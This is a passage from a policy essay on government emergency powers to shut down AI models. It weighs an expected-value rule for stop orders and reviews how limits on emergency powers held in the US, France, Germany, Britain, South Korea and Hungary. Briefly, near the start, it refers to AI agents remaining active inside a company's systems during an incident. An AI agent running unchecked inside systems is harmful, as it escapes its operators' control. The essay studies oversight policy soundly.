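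The calculation is simpler than a real emergency. It assumes that a stop order works. If the order has only an even chance of reaching the copy doing the damage, the expected benefit of stopping halves, and the threshold for a 24-hour wait rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The calculation also assumes that officials lift a mistaken order as soon as they learn the truth. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and under a law with no procedure for lifting an order, C keeps growing.

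H, the harm per hour, is also uncertain. Hugging Face had contained its intrusion by 16 July, so H there was close to zero, and on that figure officials should have stopped a model only if they were certain it was the cause. But OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and nobody outside the company knew, so officials would have had to guess the harm as well as the cause.

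The formula also doesn't account for people who gain from a false attribution, such as the hackers who attacked TV5Monde and the Olympics and tried to mislead investigators. An attacker who wants a rival's model taken offline needs only to push officials' estimate of p above the threshold, which is lowest when the answer will take longest to find. Officials can partly protect themselves by giving little weight to evidence that an attacker could easily plant, such as a claim of responsibility, and more to records that two separate organisations hold, like those that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared.

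A higher statutory threshold does not help when the person estimating p is the one who gains. Acebes told the public he had no doubt that ETA was responsible, which amounts to setting p at 100 per cent. If a minister is the only judge of the evidence, raising the threshold only changes the number the minister has to assert.

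## Whether limits on emergency powers have held

When the minister who wants to use an emergency power is also the only judge of the evidence, the only remaining protections are the power's expiry date and the people who can end it sooner. Supporters of enacting AI powers before an incident expect such limits to hold in an emergency if legislators write them in calm conditions. Critics expect governments to get around the limits by renewing the powers, or to use a power because it is available. Governments have declared hundreds of emergencies under rules written in advance, and both expectations can be checked against that record.

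### What the cross-country studies found

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. Their 2019 article for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, describes the method. They took 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down from the data of the V-Dem Institute, which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 experts on how democratic each country is. They matched these cases with two lists of declared emergencies and controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. Of the declines that coincided with an emergency, 86 per cent ended in democratic collapse.

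The 75 per cent is a relative increase, so the risk may be small even during an emergency. If 2 in every 100 democracies began to erode in an ordinary year, 3.5 in 100 would do so during an emergency, and most emergencies would still not lead to erosion. The estimate also depends on how it is calculated. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) had earlier put the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of countries over the same years.

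It is harder to know whether emergencies cause the decline. That first version called emergencies a potential "symptom of a seriously ill democracy". A country with an insurgency is more likely to declare an emergency and more likely to lose its democracy, with or without the declaration. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy may also use an emergency to do it. After the failed coup of 2016, the Turkish government jailed more than 40,000 people under emergency rule and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, but President Erdoğan had already been tightening his hold on the courts and the press for years. Controlling for wealth and inequality does not remove either problem.

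The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tried to get round this in *Emergencies* (2021) by studying natural disasters, which governments cannot cause in order to declare an emergency. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how much power an emergency gives the government, based on whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, seize property and censor the press. Then they compared the number of people each disaster killed, allowing for the number affected, the country's wealth and its form of government.

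Researchers expected stronger emergency powers to save lives in disasters but found the reverse. They estimate that a constitution granting all the powers they studied is associated with more than twice as many deaths as one granting none, and that the power to suspend rights accounts for most of the difference. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

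If governments' misuse of emergency powers explained the extra deaths, those deaths should be concentrated in the years when governments had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no significant difference between those years and others, although their estimates for the declared emergencies were imprecise. Constitutions, unlike the disasters, were not random. Countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt building inspectors, and the calculation would attribute the resulting deaths to the constitution.

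Writing emergency powers into a constitution does not seem to lead governments to declare more emergencies. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries that had them. Governments without such provisions usually rely on ordinary statutes, which tend to be easier to change. The design of the rules matters, though. Where a government can declare an emergency easily, it declares more of them after natural disasters, but the study found no such pattern for political turmoil.

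Governments mostly follow the emergency rules they have. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and found that 115, or 13 per cent, were unlawful because the government declared them improperly, broke the rules while they lasted or kept them going too long. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and governments facing political unrest did so more often than those facing natural disasters.

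The other 87 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because a government can hardly break a rule that lets it do as it likes. A high rate of violations may likewise reflect strict rules. Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful emergencies where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, but this may only mean that governments there had one more requirement they could break.

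Peltz's conference paper on established democracies between 1973 and 2018, *The abuse of emergency provisions*, linked democratic decline to emergencies over man-made events at home but found no such link for natural disasters. An AI incident would usually be man-made, and somebody would be to blame for it. Peltz also found abuse less likely where the country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that a country takes longer to return to normal when the emergency gave its executive more power.

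*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, compares three ways terrorism might damage a democracy. It tentatively concludes that the growth of the security apparatus and the rise of populist politics are more likely routes than emergency powers. If so, careful limits on emergency powers would protect a country from only part of the danger.

### The American emergencies that did not end

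On 6 March 1933, six days after the Reichstag Fire Decree, President Franklin Roosevelt declared a national emergency and closed the banks. According to Little at History.com, a Senate committee found that emergency still in effect in 1973, along with three others that people had stopped noticing.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the closest thing there is to an experiment in writing limits outside a crisis. It ended the old emergencies and made each new one lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. According to the Niskanen Center's *There's Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System*, any member of either house could also force a vote on a concurrent resolution to end one. Such a resolution needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. Senator Frank Church, quoted in LegBranch's *The National Emergencies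 Act of 1976*, said the emergency statutes would "remain on the shelf" but always be subject to review by Congress.

The main safeguard, a 1976 procedure that let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, lasted seven years. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot override the executive by a resolution that the president has no chance to veto. The ruling made the 1976 procedure unusable, and in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with one that the president can veto. The Niskanen Center points out that Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency if the president disagrees.

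President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border on 15 February 2019 to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency. They did so twice that year, and POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* notes that Trump vetoed the resolution both times. In March the House voted 248 to 181 to override the first veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. The emergency continued until his successor ended it.

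South Korea's constitution still has the rule that the United States lost, under which the legislature can end an emergency by a vote that binds the president. Late on 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law, and the army went to the National Assembly with orders to stop it from meeting. At about one in the morning, the 190 of 300 members who had got past the soldiers voted unanimously to end martial law, and it was over about six hours after it began. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* gives part of the credit to the crowds, the parliamentary staff and hesitation among the troops. Such a rule works only if parliament can sit, and in February 1933 there was no sitting Reichstag.

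The yearly renewal requirement has limited emergency powers even less than the vote has. About 50 American emergencies were in force in mid-2025. Presidents have renewed the oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared over the hostage crisis in Iran in 1979, for more than 45 years. Zhang (2026) reports on another long-running emergency in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the White House extended an emergency over drug trafficking for another year, although overdose deaths had fallen by 14 per cent. Presidents also continue to declare new emergencies, such as the one over the electricity grid in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

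The 1976 Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency. Neither house held such a vote until 2019. Emergencies accumulate when renewing one takes only a signature but ending one takes a political fight.

The number alone does not show abuse, because most of these emergencies exist to freeze the assets of named foreign officials, companies or armed groups, and few Americans feel any effect. The problem is that each one also gives the president access to the other powers in the emergency statutes.

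### The tariff cases

In most of these emergencies, presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to block or regulate transactions in foreign property. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs on almost every country. In April he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent and, the next day, to 125 per cent.

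On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court stopped President Trump from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. Six of the nine justices held that the Act does not authorise them. They did not rule on whether a trade deficit is an emergency. They found that the words "regulate" and "importation", which appear in the Act's long list of permitted measures, do not include a power to tax. Three of the six added that Congress has to be clear when it hands over a power that large, even in an emergency statute.

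The Supreme Court ruled on the global tariffs 324 days after Trump announced them. Two courts had ruled against the tariffs within two months, but the lower courts paused those decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled. The Court moved faster in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills 55 days after he ordered it.

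Even 55 days is a long time for an AI shutdown. The June order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, too short a time for any court to have dealt with it fully. The tariff ruling offers a more encouraging lesson about how to write a power. The importers won because the Act listed what a president may do and the list did not include tariffs. The Kill Switch Act allows any proportionate action, so a developer could argue that a measure was disproportionate but could seldom show that the Act did not cover that kind of measure.

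Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that Congress should reform these powers. One possible reform is to change what happens if Congress does nothing. The *Article One Act* (Office of Rep. Roy, 2026) would require Congress to approve an emergency and would limit the president's ability to declare it again without that approval. Ackerman's proposal to require rising majorities to extend an emergency starts from the same idea.

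### The PATRIOT Act and its expiry dates

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The House had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1.

The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and much of it came from earlier proposals. It allowed the police to search a home and tell the owner later, a power that senators had proposed in a 1999 bill on methamphetamine and Congress had then dropped. It also extended the orders that let police record the numbers a telephone calls to cover the internet, as the Clinton administration had proposed in 2000. Parts of the chapter on money laundering came from another bill of that year. Hitler's cabinet had used Papen's "drawer decree" in roughly the same way in February 1933, though American officials had to get their texts through Congress.

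Proposals that Congress had rejected or let die in calm times became law in a panic because they were ready, which supports the critics on one point. The other side can reply that a legislature that had already settled these questions would have had less to improvise. Voigt (2021) argues in *Contracting for Catastrophe* that the best justification for writing emergency rules in advance is that citizens and politicians tend to overreact to a catastrophe, and rules they have already agreed on can restrain them. He also warns that when a government fights an emergency with ordinary laws, the restrictions may remain after the danger has passed.

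In 2001 the Bush administration wanted its new surveillance powers to be permanent, but members of the House insisted on an expiry date, and 16 of the provisions were to end on 31 December 2005. A sitting legislature added this safeguard during the panic after the September 11 attacks, much as the wartime Reichstag passed the German detention law of 1916.

The expiry dates then produced mixed results.

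| Date | What happened to the 16 provisions |
|---|---|
| December 2005 to March 2006 | Congress extends all 16 for a few weeks at a time |
| March 2006 | It makes 14 permanent and gives the other two a new expiry date in 2009 |
| 2009 to 2011 | It extends those two several times, finally to 1 June 2015 |
| June 2015 | They lapse for a day; Congress restores them with new limits |
| 15 March 2020 | They lapse again, and Congress does not renew them |

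One of the two was section 215, which let investigators obtain business records. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of almost all Americans' telephone calls, and most members of Congress who voted for the extensions did not know about it. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The provision expired weeks later, and Congress restored it only on condition that the bulk collection stopped.

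Once critics knew about the programme, the expiry date gave them a moment when the government needed their votes, but the date did not expose the programme. The powers ended in 2020, after more than 18 years, because the two houses and the president could not agree on a new version, and ending them did not require a majority. Of the 16 provisions, 14 are still law.

The provision on delayed notice never had an expiry date. In the year to September 2013, investigators asked courts for permission to delay notice 11,129 times. Most of the requests were for drug cases, and 51 were for terrorism cases. A judge approved each search, but this use is far from the purpose that members of Congress had in mind in October 2001.

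### France from 2015 to 2017

France already had an emergency law when Islamist gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. The law, written in 1955 for the war in Algeria, lets the cabinet declare a state of emergency for 12 days, after which only parliament can extend it. President François Hollande's government declared one that night.

This is formally a stronger limit than the American one, because the emergency lapses unless parliament votes to extend it, but parliament extended it six times. The first extension, in November, passed the National Assembly by 551 votes to 6. The next two came in February and May 2016. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end that month, and that evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency by six months. It extended it again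 in December, to cover the presidential election, and in July 2017, to allow time for a new law. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two weeks short of two years after it began.

The French police's power to search homes without a judge's warrant produced little after the first weeks. Human Rights Watch reported in February 2016 that police had made more than 3,200 raids, which had led to five terrorism investigations. They had also found weapons and drugs, and some raids may have disrupted plots that never became public. But the raids took people by surprise only at the start, and the emergency lasted another 21 months after the report.

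The authorities also used the powers against people not suspected of terrorism. Before the UN climate summit opened in Paris on 30 November 2015, the interior minister placed 24 environmental activists under house arrest, arguing that the police were too busy guarding against terrorists to control protests. France's highest administrative court upheld the orders on 11 December, the day before the summit closed. Amnesty International counted 639 orders up to May 2017 that kept particular people away from demonstrations, 574 of them aimed at protests against a labour law.

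In June 2017 the Constitutional Council struck down the provision used for many of those orders because it did not sufficiently protect freedom of movement. By then the labour law had been in force for ten months.

When the emergency ended, a law of 30 October 2017 kept milder versions of four of the measures in ordinary law: security zones, the closure of places of worship, restrictions on where a suspect may live and travel, and searches of homes. This law also had an expiry date, the end of 2020, but Parliament moved it to July 2021 and then made the measures permanent.

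The permanent versions are narrower. They can be used only to prevent terrorism, and a judge must approve each search beforehand. The number of searches fell to a small fraction of what it had been under the emergency. That is a real improvement, but French officials now permanently hold powers that required a declared emergency in November 2015.

Legislatures can improve emergency law even during a crisis. France's 1955 state of emergency law had allowed the government to censor the press, but parliament deleted that power in November 2015, a week after the Paris attacks.

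### West Germany's answer to Weimar

The West German parliament spent about ten years on its emergency laws and passed them on 30 May 1968, by 384 votes to 100, over the protests of students and trade unions. Until then the United States, Britain and France had kept the right to act in an emergency to protect their troops in West Germany. Those involved knew what Article 48 had made possible, and the constitutional amendment addresses it almost point by point.

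| Under Article 48 in 1933 | Under the amendment of 1968 |
|---|---|
| The president decides that there is an emergency | Parliament declares a "state of defence" by two-thirds of the votes cast, and only if an armed attack on the country has begun or is imminent |
| With the Reichstag dissolved, nobody can cancel a decree | Nobody may dissolve parliament during a state of defence |
| If parliament cannot meet, the president and cabinet act | A committee of members of both houses, chosen in advance, acts in its place |
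| The decree lasts "until further notice" | Parliament can end the state of defence at any time by simple majority, and laws made by the committee expire within six months of its end |
| Seven basic rights can be suspended outright | Limits on a few rights only; the longest detention without a judge is four days |
| No court can review the decrees properly | The government may not impair the work of the Constitutional Court |

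The four-day limit addresses the safeguard that the 1933 decree left out. Because the limit is in the constitution, an official drafting an emergency law at night cannot omit it.

No German government has ever declared a state of defence or used the provisions on a "state of tension", a step short of war. But nobody has attacked Germany since 1968, and wartime powers go unused in peace however they are written, so the safeguards may not be the reason. Germany's experience shows that a country can keep emergency powers in its constitution for more than half a century without abusing them, but not whether the safeguards would hold in a war.

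The powers that sounded most alarming in 1968 have never been used, but two other parts of the package have seen regular use. One lets the army help after natural disasters, as it has in several floods. The other lets the intelligence services open letters and tap telephones without telling the person, under the supervision of a parliamentary body instead of a court. It requires no declared emergency, and the services have relied on it ever since.

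German governments have also bypassed the emergency constitution by using ordinary laws. After left-wing terrorists kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, head of the employers' federation, in September 1977, the government wanted to cut their imprisoned comrades off from each other and from their lawyers. It asked parliament for an ordinary law, which passed within days and is still in force. In 2020 the government fought Covid-19 mainly under the infection protection law.

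### Britain's short deadlines

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has the tightest time limits of these laws, at seven and 30 days, though ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse. The regulations may not ban strikes, conscript anyone, create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, or amend the Human Rights Act. Ministers must also be satisfied that existing law would be too slow or too weak.

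Short deadlines worked reasonably well under Britain's Emergency Powers Act 1920, which the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 replaced. The 1920 Act required a new proclamation every month to keep an emergency in force. Governments declared twelve emergencies under it, the last in 1973, and all of them ended. They renewed the one for the General Strike of 1926 until that December, because the miners stayed on strike long after the other unions had gone back to work.

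The 2004 rules have had no such test. Even in 2020 ministers relied mostly on the 1984 public health Act, which had less strict requirements. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found a similar pattern in other countries. They counted 99 governments that had declared a Covid-19 emergency by 10 May 2020, and found that governments with wide powers to rule by decree tended to use those powers instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency. The American government likewise used a looser law, export control, against Anthropic in June.

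### Which limits worked

| Limit | Where it held | Where it failed or proved weak |
|---|---|---|
| The power ends unless the legislature votes to keep it | Two PATRIOT Act provisions, 2020; Britain's twelve emergencies under the 1920 Act | France, six extensions; 14 PATRIOT Act provisions made permanent |
| The power ends unless the executive renews it | No clear case | The post-9/11 emergency, renewed for 25 years |
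| The legislature can end it by simple majority | South Korea, 2024 | Germany, 1930 and 1933, when the president could dissolve the Reichstag |
| The legislature can end it only with the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote | The Covid-19 emergency, which Congress and President Biden ended together in 2023 | The border emergency, 2019 |
| A court can review it | The steel mills, 55 days | The tariffs, 324 days; the French activists, after nearly the whole summit |
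| The law lists the permitted measures | The tariff ruling, 2026 | Powers borrowed from other laws, as with export control |

Automatic expiry has worked best, provided that someone other than the user of the power must vote to renew it. Even then, legislators renew readily while people are frightened. The French parliament voted on renewal every two to seven months, and each vote passed easily. But the PATRIOT Act's expiry dates eventually gave opponents bargaining power, and a deadline of a month or less at least forces the government to explain itself often.

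Review works poorly when the reviewer can only comment. Congress has had the right to debate every American emergency twice a year since 1976 and has rarely done so. The British amendment on AI has the same weakness because it provides for a debate but no vote. Courts can strike down a measure, but unless they suspend it while they consider the case, they usually rule after the people affected have lost what they were trying to protect.

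The evidence for this ranking is moderate at best. The cases come from a few rich democracies with good records, and they differ in many ways besides their time limits. The cross-country studies cover far more countries, but they measure the wording of constitutions crudely and cannot separate the effect of an emergency from that of the crisis behind it. None of the cases concerns a power aimed at companies and machines. A shutdown order is more like the American sanctions, which have lasted for decades without much domestic harm, than like French house arrest.

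The evidence is weakest on the danger that worries critics most, a government that wants to abuse the power. Johnson argues in *Normalizing Emergencies* that constitutions collapse when permissive laws are combined with an executive who ignores unwritten limits, and that either alone is less dangerous. In Hungary, written limits failed too. Viktor Orbán's government repeatedly rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, and from 2015 the country was under one state of emergency after another, over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. The institute chose its five countries because their democracies had declined, so its cases show how abuse happens but not how often. Hungary also shows the limit of what any clause can do, because Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change any rule that stood in its way.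 Ackerman's escalator would not have stopped it until the third extension.
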